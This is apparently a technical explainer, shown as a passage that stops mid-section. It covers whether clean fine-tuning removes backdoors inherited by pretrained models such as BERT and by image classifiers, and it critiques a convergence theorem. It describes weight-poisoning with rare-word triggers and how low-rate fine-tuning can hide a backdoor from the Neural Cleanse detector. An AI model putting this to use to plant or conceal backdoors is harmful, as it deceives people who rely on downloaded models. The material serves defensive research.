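# How learning rate, training length and dataset size affect whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor

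## Backdoors, fine-tuning and the settings that control it

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a trained-in behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a pattern of pixels, a word or a longer string. On other inputs the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning training data. They insert the trigger into some of the examples, change their labels to a target label, and train a model on the mixture.

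Most people who use large models do not train them from scratch. They download a pretrained model, often from a public hub, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for their own task. Clean fine-tuning is fine-tuning on data that contains no poisoned examples, and a backdoor that was already in the model before clean fine-tuning began is an inherited backdoor. Clean fine-tuning sometimes removes an inherited backdoor and sometimes leaves it almost intact. Much of the difference depends on settings that the user chooses for other reasons, such as the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the size of the dataset.

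In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) altered the weights of BERT, a pretrained language model, so that a rare token such as "cf" would later control a sentiment classifier. An unsuspecting user downloads these weights and fine-tunes them on SST-2, a public set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The resulting classifier scores 92.3% on ordinary sentences, against 92.9% for one built from untouched BERT, a gap unlikely to raise suspicion. But adding "cf" to any negative sentence in the test set turns the output positive. For one complaint about a "lifeless movie", the classifier's confidence that the review was positive rose from 0.10% to 100%. The attackers chose rare words because ordinary text would accidentally trigger a backdoor tied to a common word, and ordinary fine-tuning would probably overwrite it.

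The user in this scenario never shows the model the trigger with a correct label and never directly penalises the backdoor behaviour, so the training is untargeted. Some defences target the backdoor. For example, Neural Cleanse, described by Sha, He and colleagues (2022) in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, reconstructs a likely trigger and then trains the model on triggered images with the correct labels.

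### Attack success rate and its floor

The usual measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour. For a classifier:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs with another true label that the model assigns to the target label}}{\text{all triggered inputs with another true label}}$$

ASR is measured only on inputs whose true label differs from the target label, because a positive review that is still classified as positive with "cf" in it doesn't show whether "cf" had any effect. For example, if a tester inserts the trigger into 400 negative reviews and the model classifies 380 as positive, the ASR is 95%. Kurita and colleagues call the same quantity the label flip rate. Models that write text have no target label, so testers measure the share of responses that show the backdoor behaviour. *A Survey on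 Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (2022) gives the example of toxic language.

Clean accuracy is the companion measure: accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

ASR almost never falls to zero, because classifiers make mistakes. A sentiment model with no backdoor will label some negative reviews positive, whether or not they contain the trigger "cf". Kurita and colleagues measured an ASR of 4.2% for clean BERT on SST-2, so a backdoored model whose ASR has fallen to 4% on that task has no measurable backdoor left.

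The floor, meaning how often a model without a backdoor gives triggered inputs the target label, depends heavily on the trigger. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, ran triggered test sets through BERT models trained only on clean SST-2 data. The models gave the target label to 8.9% of inputs when the trigger was an inserted word, 25% when it was a particular sentence structure, and between 79% and 85% when it was a writing style (poetry, Shakespeare, the Bible or song lyrics). Rewriting a review as verse produces odd text that the classifier handles badly. It can also change the review's sentiment, which makes the target label correct.

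Shen and colleagues therefore proposed subtracting the clean model's ASR from the backdoored model's, and called the result the attack success rate difference. For the poetry trigger, this is 93.4% minus 79.5%, or about 14 points. If fine-tuning lowered the backdoored model's ASR from 93% to 80%, the backdoor would be gone even though the raw ASR would still be high.

A single ASR measured after fine-tuning also doesn't show how ASR changed along the way. A survival curve does, by plotting ASR against steps, epochs, data volume or learning rate. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023) drew such curves for image classifiers that they fine-tuned repeatedly on fresh clean data, measuring ASR after each update. They then summarized each curve by the number of updates during which ASR stayed above a chosen threshold of 50%. This number makes attacks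 easy to compare, but it is crude, because a backdoor that still works on 45 of every 100 triggered images counts as gone. Survival curves from different papers may also use different units on the horizontal axis. One update in Li, Bhagoji and colleagues' default setup is five epochs, while Sha and colleagues plot ASR after every epoch, so five points on Sha's curve may cover the same amount of training as one point on Li's.

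### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Training changes a model in small steps. The software takes a batch of examples, computes a loss $L$ that says how wrong the model's outputs are, and works out the gradient $\nabla L$, the direction in which each weight would have to move to raise the loss fastest. Then it moves the weights $\theta$ the opposite way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

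That is one step, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. An epoch is one pass through the dataset. The procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), where "stochastic" means that each batch is a random sample.

The learning rate can change during a run according to a schedule, and schedules vary a good deal between backdoor studies. Kurita and colleagues decreased the rate linearly. Sha and colleagues varied it between 0.0003 and 0.1 in an early phase, then between 0.0003 and 0.001. Li and colleagues compared a constant rate of 0.01 with a triangular schedule that rises from zero to a peak of 0.5 and then falls back. The triangular schedule's average rate is 0.25, which is 25 times the constant rate, so the two schedules differ in average rate as well as shape.

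Momentum makes each step depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one. In the form given in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017), the software keeps a running total $m$. At every step it multiplies $m$ by a factor $\beta$, adds the new gradient times the learning rate, and moves the weights by $m$. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the steps grow to $1/(1-\beta)$ times their size without momentum, which is ten times at the common setting $\beta = 0.9$. SGD with momentum at a learning rate of 0.01, the default of Li and colleagues, can therefore move weights as fast as plain SGD at 0.1.

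Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, regardless of the data. In the usual form of AdamW, an optimizer discussed below, the fraction removed per step is the learning rate times a decay factor $\lambda$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical $\lambda$ for large language models. At a learning rate of 2e-5 (0.00002), each step then removes two millionths of each weight, and 900 steps remove less than 0.2% of it.

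The last distinction is how many weights the training updates. Full fine-tuning updates all of them, so each fine-tuned copy of a model the size of GPT-3 means storing another 175 billion weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains only a small addition $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes $Wx + BAx$. According to *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, this can cut the number of trainable weights in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000.

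### Why a rate for Adam and a rate for SGD are different quantities

Studies of image classifiers often use SGD with learning rates around 0.01, while studies of text models mostly use the Adam optimizer (Kingma and Ba, 2014) with rates around 2e-5. Rates for the two optimizers are not directly comparable, so a rate 500 times smaller does not mean that the weights change 500 times less.

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight: $m$, which follows the gradient $g$, and $v$, which follows its square. With the default settings of Kingma and Ba, $m$ moves a tenth of the way towards the newest gradient at each step, and $v$ moves a thousandth of the way towards the newest square. Adam then divides the first average by the root of the second and multiplies the result by the learning rate:

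$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}$$

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If a weight gets the same gradient $g$ at every step, $\hat m$ is about $g$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is about the size of $g$, so their ratio is about plus or minus one. The weight then moves by about $\eta$, however large or small the gradient is. Kingma and Ba describe the learning rate as an approximate upper bound on how far a weight moves in one step. When the gradients are noisy and keep changing sign, $\hat m$ shrinks and the step gets shorter.

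Under plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.01, a weight with a steady gradient of 0.001 moves by 0.00001 per step. Under Adam with a learning rate of 2e-5, it moves by 0.00002, which is twice as far. If the gradient is 0.1 instead, SGD moves the weight by 0.001, fifty times as far as Adam does. No fixed factor converts one kind of learning rate to the other, because the ratio depends on the gradient, which differs between weights and changes during training.

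AdamW, Loshchilov and Hutter's variant of Adam, applies weight decay separately from the gradient and shrinks all weights at the same rate. Many implementations of Adam added the decay to the gradient, so the division by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ rescaled it too, and weights with large gradients decayed less than the rest.

### Counting steps

The number of steps in a run follows from three choices:

$$\text{steps} = \frac{\text{epochs} \times \text{examples}}{\text{batch size}}$$

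Fine-tuning on 9,600 examples in batches of 32 takes 300 steps per epoch, or 900 steps for 3 epochs. The summed learning rate, which is the total of the learning rates at every step, is a rough measure of how far training can move the weights. At a constant learning rate of 2e-5 it is 900 × 0.00002 = 0.018, and at 1e-4 it is 0.09. In the table, only one setting changes at a time.

| Run | Steps | Summed learning rate |
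|---|---|---|
| 9,600 examples, batch 32, 3 epochs, constant 2e-5 | 900 | 0.018 |
| Same, learning rate 1e-4 | 900 | 0.09 |
| Same as the top row, with linear decay to zero | 900 | about 0.009 |
| Same as the top row, 6 epochs | 1,800 | 0.036 |
| Same as the top row, 19,200 examples | 1,800 | 0.036 |
| Same as the top row, batch 8 | 3,600 | 0.072 |

With Adam, the sum of the learning rates over all steps roughly limits how far a weight can move. A weight rarely moves by more than the learning rate in one step, so over 900 steps at 2e-5 it could move by about 0.018 at most, and only if every step went in the same direction. With SGD, the size of each step also depends on the gradient, so the sum is useful only for comparing similar runs. Even with Adam, 180 steps at 1e-4 also add up to 0.018 but may not affect a backdoor in the same way as 900 steps at 2e-5.

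The rows for 6 epochs and for 19,200 examples are identical, which is a problem for anyone reading this literature. Practitioners tend to fix the number of epochs by habit; *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) traces the usual three for BERT to a recommendation by the model's creators. With the number of epochs fixed, doubling the data also doubles the number of training steps. If a backdoor disappears after fine-tuning on more clean data, the extra steps alone may have removed it.

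Work outside the backdoor literature suggests that apparent effects of dataset size may come largely from the number of training steps. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) fine-tuned BERT on 1,000 examples from each of three larger datasets, using 25 random seeds per dataset. Three epochs on the small sets produced many more failed runs than training on the full data, but training on the small sets for as many steps as on the full data removed most of that difference. *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models* (2022) likewise found that larger datasets changed BERT's internal layers more, and that the effect mostly vanished once every run had the same number of steps. Neither study tested backdoors, so the result may not carry over, but anyone who claims that dataset size itself has an effect needs to show that the number of steps doesn't explain it.

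Holding the number of training steps fixed helps separate the effect of dataset size from that of training length. For example, 9,600 examples for 3 epochs and 4,800 examples for 6 epochs give the same number of steps at the same batch size. The number of repetitions still differs, because a smaller dataset needs more epochs to reach the same number of steps.

Batch size also makes the effect of the learning rate hard to isolate, because a smaller batch means more steps per epoch. Kurita and colleagues tested a harsher setting in which they raised the learning rate from 2e-5 to 5e-5 and cut the batch size from 32 to 8. The rate was 2.5 times as high and there were four times as many steps, so the learning rate summed over all steps rose tenfold.

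### Reading a fall in ASR

Large learning rates tend to remove backdoors, but they can also ruin the model, and a ruined model can have any attack success rate (ASR). On the film-review task, a model that always answers "negative" has an ASR of zero, and one that always answers "positive" has an ASR of 100%. Something similar happened in a run by Kurita and colleagues where the loss diverged. ASR was 100%, which would suggest a perfect attack if clean accuracy had not also been reported as 50.9%, about chance for two labels.

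Clean accuracy reveals severe failures but not how much of the change in ASR comes from the fine-tuning itself. Measuring that requires a matched clean control, which is a model without a backdoor that gets the same fine-tuning. This control extends the subtraction that Shen and colleagues proposed, because a clean model's ASR can also change with the settings. Under the harsher setting of Kurita and colleagues, the ASR of clean BERT rose from 4.2% to 6.3%. The ASR of clean XLNet, another pretrained language model, rose from 6.5% to 12.9%, while its clean accuracy dropped from 93.9% to 85.4%.

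A backdoored XLNet from the same experiments ended at an ASR of 13.6% and a clean accuracy of 85.6%, a loss of about eight points of accuracy. Its ASR was only 0.7 points above the control's, a difference that could easily be noise, and this fine-tuning lowers XLNet's accuracy by about as much with or without a backdoor. Without the control, a reader might conclude that part of the backdoor survived and that removing the rest caused the loss of accuracy.

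## Theory: why clean training should erase a backdoor, and why it can fail to

Li and colleagues argue that clean fine-tuning will erase an inherited backdoor if it goes on for long enough, even though it isn't aimed at the backdoor. In their analysis, poisoning moves a model's weights away from where clean data alone would have put them, and clean fine-tuning moves them back.

### The convergence argument

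The attacker trains the model on a mixed loss:

$$L_{\text{mix}}(\theta) = \alpha L_p(\theta) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)$$

Here $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary loss on clean data, and $\alpha$ is the share of the training data that the attacker poisoned. The backdoor loss $L_p$ compares the model's outputs on triggered inputs with the attacker's target label, so it is low when the backdoor works. The attacker's training ends at $\theta_{\text{mix}}$, the minimum of the mixed loss. Training on clean data alone would end at $\theta_0$, the minimum of the clean loss.

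Li and colleagues assume that both losses are strongly convex and smooth. A strongly convex loss is shaped like a single bowl, and its slope rises by at least a constant $\sigma$ per unit of distance from the bottom. In a smooth loss, the slope changes by at most a constant $\gamma$ per unit of distance. These constants are $\sigma_b$ and $\gamma_b$ for the clean loss (the $b$ stands for "benign") and $\sigma_p$ and $\gamma_p$ for the backdoor loss.

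Lemma 4.2 in their paper limits how far poisoning can displace the weights:

$$\|\theta_{\text{mix}} - \theta_0\| \le \frac{\alpha\,\|\nabla L_p(\theta_0)\|}{\alpha\sigma_p + (1-\alpha)\sigma_b}$$

The proof uses the gradient of the mixed loss at $\theta_0$ and $\theta_{\text{mix}}$. At $\theta_0$ the clean loss has zero gradient, so the gradient of the mixed loss is $\alpha\nabla L_p(\theta_0)$. At $\theta_{\text{mix}}$ the gradient of the mixed loss is zero. Because the mixed loss is strongly convex, its gradient must change by at least a fixed amount per unit of distance between the two points, and this amount is the denominator in the lemma. Dividing the size of the total change by this amount gives an upper bound on the distance. The bound grows with $\alpha$, so heavier poisoning can push the weights further.

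Theorem 4.3 then says how long the return takes. With SGD on clean data and a learning rate of $1/(\sigma_b t)$ at step $t$, the weights come within a distance $\epsilon$ of $\theta_0$ after this many steps:

$$\frac{\alpha\,\gamma_p}{\epsilon\,(\alpha\sigma_p + (1-\alpha)\sigma_b)}$$

If the two losses have the same $\sigma$, doubling the poison share doubles the number of steps. Halving $\epsilon$ also doubles it.

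This schedule starts at $1/\sigma_b$ and then falls to a half, a third and a quarter of that. Li and colleagues state in Corollary 4.4, titled "Large initial learning rates speed up backdoor removal", that it gives the fastest convergence to $\theta_0$.

This argument relies mainly on strong convexity. A strongly convex loss has one minimum, and the clean data alone determine where it is, so a model that reaches it retains no trace of the poisoning. But a neural network's loss has many minima, and a backdoored network is probably close to one already, because it classifies clean inputs correctly.

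The theorem also requires clean data from the original distribution, the same kind of data as the clean part of the attacker's training set. Li and colleagues leave other data to future work. The theorem doesn't cover fine-tuning a downloaded language model for a new task, because the new task has a different optimum, where the backdoor may or may not work.

### Two steps that do not hold as written

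Lemma 4.2 contains the gradient norm $\|\nabla L_p(\theta_0)\|$, but in Theorem 4.3 the smoothness constant $\gamma_p$ has taken its place. The proof justifies this by the smoothness of the clean loss, although $\gamma_p$ belongs to the backdoor loss. More importantly, smoothness limits how fast a gradient changes and not how large it is. If $\theta_p$ is the minimum of the backdoor loss alone, where its gradient is zero, smoothness gives:

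$$\|\nabla L_p(\theta_0)\| \le \gamma_p\,\|\theta_0 - \theta_p\|$$

The theorem therefore lacks a factor, the distance between the best weights for the clean task and the best weights for the backdoor. The formula is right only if that distance is at most one. The factor is easy to add, but it is also the part of the formula that would differ most between backdoors.

The other problem is more serious. To show that the weights approach $\theta_0$, Li and colleagues borrow a recursion from Rakhlin, Shamir and Sridharan (2011), in *Making Gradient Descent Optimal for Strongly Convex Stochastic Optimization*. In the present notation, the original is:

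$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta_0\|^2 \le \left(1-\frac{2}{t}\right)\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_t-\theta_0\|^2 + \frac{G^2}{\sigma_b^2 t^2}$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the random choice of batches, and $G^2$ is an upper bound on the average squared size of the gradients. Li and colleagues' version uses distances instead of squared distances, and the smoothness constant $\gamma_b$ instead of $G$.

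From this recursion, Rakhlin and colleagues derive that the squared distance after $T$ steps is at most $4G^2/(\sigma_b^2 T)$. The bound on the distance itself therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving $\epsilon$ takes four times as many steps.

The recursion also undermines the theorem's conclusion about the poison share $\alpha$. At $t=2$ the factor $1-2/t$ is zero, so the first term vanishes and the result no longer depends on the starting distance, which is the only way $\alpha$ enters the theorem. Li and colleagues keep $\alpha$ in the formula by assuming that the starting distance is larger than $\gamma_b^2/\sigma_b^2$, an assumption that appears in the proof but not in the theorem. For a loss with $\gamma_b = 10$ and $\sigma_b = 0.01$, this means a starting distance of more than a million. If the assumption fails, their bound no longer contains $\alpha$. In Rakhlin and colleagues'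 analysis, the squared starting distance cannot exceed $4G^2/\sigma_b^2$, because a model that starts further away has larger gradients and so a larger $G$.

The main conclusion still holds that, under strong convexity, enough clean training brings the weights back to the clean optimum. But the claim that heavier poisoning takes proportionally longer to undo does not hold, and Li and colleagues' own experiments on image classifiers contradict it.

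Corollary 4.4 has no separate proof. The closest thing is an appendix in which Rakhlin and colleagues explain why the learning rate should fall like $1/t$. If it falls faster, the steps don't add up to enough movement, and if it falls more slowly, the randomness of the batches keeps pushing the weights away from the optimum. This supports lowering the rate over time, but it doesn't show that $1/\sigma_b$ is the best starting rate, and nobody knows $\sigma_b$ for a real network.

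### An illustration with two directions

A model with only two weights shows how the learning rate enters. The following loss is an illustration and doesn't come from any of the papers:

$$L_{\text{clean}}(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10\,x^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0.01\,y^2$$

The loss on clean data curves steeply along the weight $x$ but hardly depends on the weight $y$, which carries the backdoor. Poisoning has pushed $y$ away from zero, and clean fine-tuning should bring it back. Each step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $x$ by $1-10\eta$ and $y$ by $1-0.01\eta$.

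| Learning rate | Factor on $x$ per step | Share of $y$ left after 1,000 steps | Steps until 5% of $y$ is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 90% | about 30,000 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 37% | about 3,000 |
| 0.19 | −0.9 | 15% | about 1,600 |
| 0.21 | −1.1 | 12%, but $x$ diverges | about 1,400, but $x$ diverges |

At a learning rate of 0.01, fine-tuning fits the clean task long before it removes the backdoor. After 100 steps, less than 0.01% of any error in $x$ remains, but 99% of $y$ is still there. The loss curve is flat by then, so a user watching it would see no reason to keep training.

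A higher rate removes the backdoor faster, but only up to 0.2. Above that, each step overshoots the minimum in $x$, the steep direction, and lands farther from it than it started. At a rate of 0.21, the error in $x$ grows by 10% per step. The steep direction therefore limits how high the rate can be, while progress in the shallow direction is fastest near that limit. This is why the learning rates that remove backdoors can lie close to the ones that ruin the model.

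The schedule in Corollary 4.4 makes the conflict extreme. With $\sigma_b = 0.01$, it starts at a learning rate of 100, which sets $y$ to zero in one step but multiplies $x$ by −999. Rakhlin and colleagues' algorithm moves the weights back into a permitted region whenever a step takes them outside it, a safeguard that ordinary fine-tuning lacks.

The example also explains why simple theory predicts that survival depends on the summed learning rate. When the rate varies from step to step, the share of $y$ that remains is approximately

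$$\prod_t (1 - 0.01\,\eta_t) \approx \exp\!\left(-0.01 \sum_t \eta_t\right)$$

so only the sum of the rates matters. A rate that falls linearly from 0.19 to zero over 1,000 steps sums to 95 and leaves 39% of $y$. A constant rate of 0.1 sums to 100 and leaves 37%. The prediction relies on plain gradient descent and a fixed curvature, and a later removal trial on a large language model puts it to the test.

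### When clean data leave almost no gradient

Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Amnesia*, argue that ordinary fine-tuning does little to remove a backdoor. A backdoored model usually performs well on clean inputs, so its loss on further clean data is small. A small loss gives small gradients, so the weights barely change and the backdoor remains. They add that the problem is worse when the clean dataset is small (less than 10% of the original training data).

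In a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient from an example shrinks as its loss falls, because the gradient is proportional to the gap between the probabilities the model assigns and the correct label. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 60%, the gap is 0.4. At 99.9%, the gap is 0.001, which is 400 times smaller.

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, turned this reasoning into a theorem about language models. They define forgetting as the rise in a model's loss on its old tasks, and prove that one SGD step on a batch with loss $L$ causes at most this much:

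$$C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L} + C_2\,\eta^2 L$$

$C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants that depend on the network. When steps are small, the first term dominates, so a batch with a loss of 0.01 can cause at most a tenth of the forgetting that a batch with a loss of 1 can. A learning rate ten times as high would raise the limit for the first batch to that of the second.

Prashant and colleagues don't discuss backdoors, but their proof puts an upper limit on how much the model's output probabilities can change for any input, including triggered ones. This implies that a backdoor can't fade quickly when $\eta\sqrt{L}$ is small, but an upper limit can't be used to predict whether it will fade when $\eta\sqrt{L}$ is large.

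Their experiments support the idea that high-loss steps cause much of the damage. They taught the language model Qwen3-4B facts about invented authors. Standard fine-tuning lowered its scores on four general benchmarks by 9.6 points on average. A schedule that made the learning rate inversely proportional to $\sqrt{L}$ left the average unchanged, and the model learned the new facts roughly as well (83.3% against 83.5%). It is an open question whether such a schedule would also preserve a backdoor.

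The vanishing-gradient argument is weaker for Adam than for SGD, because a small but steady gradient doesn't shorten Adam's steps. But a model that fits the data well mostly receives gradients that change sign from batch to batch, and these largely cancel under Adam too.

Zhu, Tang and colleagues address this by deliberately creating a large loss. They give clean inputs randomly chosen wrong labels and train the model on them until its accuracy collapses, which for ten classes means below 20%. Then they train it on correct labels to restore the original task. On three image datasets, they report removing the backdoor almost completely, using clean data equal to 0.1% of the training set for the first stage and 10% for the second. This fits the argument but doesn't show that large gradients removed the backdoor, because the random labels that produce them also break the connection between the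 model's features and every label, including the one the attacker chose.

### Slow or never

The convergence argument and the vanishing-gradient argument conflict less than they seem to. In the two-weight example, once $x$ has settled, the only gradient left is $0.01\,y$, which has nearly vanished but still removes the backdoor eventually.

The disagreement is over whether the clean loss slopes away from the backdoor at all. If it slopes even slightly, more steps or a higher learning rate will eventually remove the backdoor, but if it is flat along $y$, training will not move $y$ at any learning rate or for any number of steps. The assumption of strong convexity rules out the flat case, but a large network has far more weights than it needs to fit its clean data, so flat or nearly flat directions are likely.

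Direction matters as well as size. For a small SGD step, the change in the backdoor loss is approximately

$$\Delta L_p \approx -\eta\,\|\nabla L_p\|\,\|\nabla L_{\text{clean}}\|\cos\phi$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the two gradients. A step weakens the backdoor only if it raises the backdoor loss, which to a first approximation requires the gradients to point in roughly opposite directions. If they are at right angles, the first-order effect is zero at any learning rate. *BadCLIP++* (2026) analyses a clean step on a backdoored image-and-text model in terms of the same angle and the learning rate.

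Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, drawing on research into continual learning, which studies how networks forget old tasks while learning new ones. They treat the clean task, the backdoor and the removal as three tasks in sequence. They argue that complete removal requires the third task to overlap with the backdoor without affecting the clean task. Ordinary clean fine-tuning does nearly the opposite, since it trains on the clean task and overlaps with the backdoor only by accident.

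### Measurements along the path

Researchers can check part of this directly by examining the weights between a backdoored model and its fine-tuned version. Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, drew a straight line from the backdoored weights ($t=0$) through the fine-tuned weights ($t=1$) to a point the same distance beyond ($t=2$). They measured clean loss, backdoor loss, accuracy and ASR at points along the line. They tested four attacks on PreAct-ResNet18, an image classifier, and fine-tuned on all the clean data they had so that a shortage of data could not explain a failure to remove the backdoor.

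Between $t=0$ and $t=1$, clean loss fell steadily. Backdoor loss rose for the BadNets attack, which uses a fixed patch as its trigger, but stayed low for WaNet, Input-aware and SSBA, whose triggers vary from image to image. Those three backdoors therefore still worked after fine-tuning. Slightly beyond $t=1$, however, their backdoor loss rose sharply and ASR dropped, with little effect on clean loss. Fine-tuning had moved these three models in a direction that removes the backdoor, but not far enough.

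Wei and colleagues explain the sharp rise with a second-order approximation. They assume that the backdoored weights sit at a minimum of the backdoor loss. Near a minimum the first-order effect of any movement is zero, and the loss grows with the square of the distance:

$$L_p(\theta_t) - L_p(\theta_{\text{start}}) \approx \frac{t^2}{2}\, d^{\top} H d$$

Here $d$ is the full movement from fine-tuning and $H$ describes the curvature of the backdoor loss. Moving twice as far in the same direction raises the backdoor loss four times as much. Doubling the learning rate would have the same effect if it doubles the distance, which is another reason to expect the learning rate to matter a lot. However, the approximation holds only near the starting point, and $H$ may be zero in some directions, so moving farther does not guarantee a higher backdoor loss.

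In *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024) found results that seem to fit the convergence argument better. They planted BadNets backdoors in ResNet18 classifiers for CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and GTSRB (traffic signs), and interpolated between the backdoored and fine-tuned weights. Along that line, clean loss stayed flat, backdoor loss rose gradually, and ASR fell almost to zero. The two studies agree on BadNets, the attack both tested, but Wei and colleagues also measured attacks with less uniform triggers.

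Pham and colleagues also made backdoored models in flat regions of the loss. ASR stayed high along the whole path from these models to their fine-tuned versions. The gradients early in fine-tuning were much smaller than for ordinary backdoored models, as expected from the vanishing-gradient argument.

They fine-tuned the ordinary models with SGD for 50 epochs at two learning rates, on clean data amounting to 5% of the training images. For BadNets on traffic signs, ASR was 93.3% after fine-tuning at 0.005 and 3.1% at 0.01, while clean accuracy was about 97% at both rates. Doubling the rate never has such an abrupt effect in the two-weight example. A likely reason is that ASR measures only how often the classifier picks the target label, which it does whenever the trigger outweighs the rest of the image. ASR can therefore stay high while the backdoor weakens, and then collapse.

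The traffic-sign result also shows that the learning rate that removes a backdoor isn't always close to the rate that damages the model. The two were close on ImageNet-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. Fine-tuning at 0.005 cut the BadNets ASR from 99.4% to 6.7% but lowered clean accuracy from 89.7% to 73.3%. At 0.01, accuracy fell to 51.4% and ASR rose slightly to 10.5%, probably because the damaged model was making more mistakes of every kind. The small clean dataset may also have caused some of the damage, but there was no matched clean control to separate its effect from that of the learning rate.

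Other evidence suggests that backdoor-free weights with good clean accuracy exist fairly close to backdoored ones. *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes paths of high clean accuracy between two backdoored models. ASR is close to 100% at both ends but drops to nearly zero a tenth of the way along, with similar clean accuracy. The two ends are different models, so a tenth of the path may still be further than ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights.

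### Which account fits which result

The convergence argument explains why ASR can decline gradually over a run, and why a higher learning rate speeds this up. It does not easily explain the points beyond $t=1$. If fine-tuning had been heading for the bottom of a steep bowl, going well past the bottom should have raised the clean loss, but the loss hardly rose. The loss surface is therefore either very shallow in that direction or not bowl-shaped.

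The vanishing-gradient argument explains why a backdoor can survive fine-tuning on plenty of clean data, and why it is more likely to survive in flat regions, but not why the same clean fine-tuning removed BadNets and failed to remove WaNet from the same type of network. The clean loss was presumably small in both cases, so the difference more likely comes from the angle between the gradients or how strongly the clean loss curves along each backdoor's direction.

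Neither argument is much help in judging how completely a backdoor has been removed. Zhu, Wei and colleagues tested models that three specialised defences had cleaned to a low ASR. A few epochs of training on data with a small number of poisoned examples raised ASR back above 80% in most cases, while models that had never had a backdoor largely resisted the same training. These defences do more than plain fine-tuning, so the result may not apply to it exactly. But if the cleaned models' weights had returned to the clean optimum, as Theorem 4.3 describes, those models would have resisted the training too. A low ASR is therefore not evidence enough that the weights have returned to that optimum.

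## Learning-rate experiments on image classifiers

Most direct tests of how the learning rate affects an inherited backdoor date from 2022 to 2024 and use small convolutional image classifiers. These networks take little compute to train, so researchers could repeat the same fine-tuning at rates that differ by a factor of 100 or even 1,000. The results match the theory's main prediction that higher rates remove backdoors faster and eventually damage the model. They also suggest that raising the rate steeply and lowering it again within the same run can avoid this damage.

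### Repeated updates on drifting data

Li and colleagues followed their convergence argument with experiments on models that the owner keeps updating. They split the training images of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs) into two halves, trained ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, on the first half, and used the second for 15 updates. Before each update they rotated the digits by another 4 degrees or shifted the hue of the photographs by another 0.02. The owner has a good reason to keep fine-tuning, because without updates accuracy would have dropped from 99% to 46% on the digits and from 92% to 74% on the photographs.

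The experiments used a default rate of 0.01 because it gave the best clean accuracy of the rates tried. They tested BadNets, WaNet (which warps the image slightly) and Blended (which lays a faint second image over the whole picture). The attacker poisoned 10% of the data once, either in the first half or in the first update, and all later data were clean. Survival was the number of updates with ASR above 50%, up to a maximum of 14, averaged over five models.

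At the default rate, ASR declined gradually over the updates while clean accuracy stayed level. Backdoors inserted during initial training usually lasted longer than those inserted during an update.

Li and colleagues varied the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 and found that it made a large difference. At 0.5, one update removed every backdoor, but after 15 updates clean accuracy had fallen from 99% to 91% on the digits and from 92% to 60% on the photographs.

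Training for 20 epochs per update instead of 5 shortened the backdoor's survival in most cases, but only slightly, and Li and colleagues concluded that raising the learning rate is more effective. They suggest that the weights may get stuck in a local minimum. A simpler explanation is that they multiplied the rate by 100 but the number of epochs by only 4. A fair comparison would be between 20 epochs at a rate of 0.01 and 5 epochs at 0.04, because both have the same summed learning rate.

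To avoid the loss of accuracy, Li and colleagues ran each update with the triangular schedule that peaks at 0.5. The schedule, called slanted triangular learning rates, comes from work on text classifiers. In most cases it removed the backdoor in a single update. Accuracy after all 15 updates was 99% on the digits and 91% on the photographs, about the same as at the start. The schedule worked even when the attacker had poisoned several updates in a row.

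The triangular schedule and a constant learning rate of 0.5 both removed the backdoors, although the schedule's summed learning rate was half as large. On the photographs, the model ended with 91% accuracy under the schedule and 60% under the constant rate, probably because the schedule lowers the rate towards the end. High rates disturb the weights that the clean task needs as well as those that carry the backdoor. At the low rates that follow, training on clean data restores performance on the clean task, but nothing in that data directly reinforces the backdoor.

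Fine-tuning at a low learning rate may hide a backdoor from detectors like Neural Cleanse well before removing it. Neural Cleanse gives each model an anomaly score and flags any model that scores above 2. BadNets models scored 3.13 before fine-tuning and 1.00 after one update on clean data, and the scores for Blended and WaNet also fell below 2. The detector searches for a small change that flips almost every image to the same label, so it can miss a backdoor that works less often. Lowering the required share of flipped images from 99% to 50% made it flag models that had no backdoor.

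### Poison share, trigger and new data

The convex theorem predicts that heavier poisoning takes longer to undo. In the experiments, backdoor survival rose at first with the share of poisoned data, then fell and eventually reached zero for all three attacks on both datasets.

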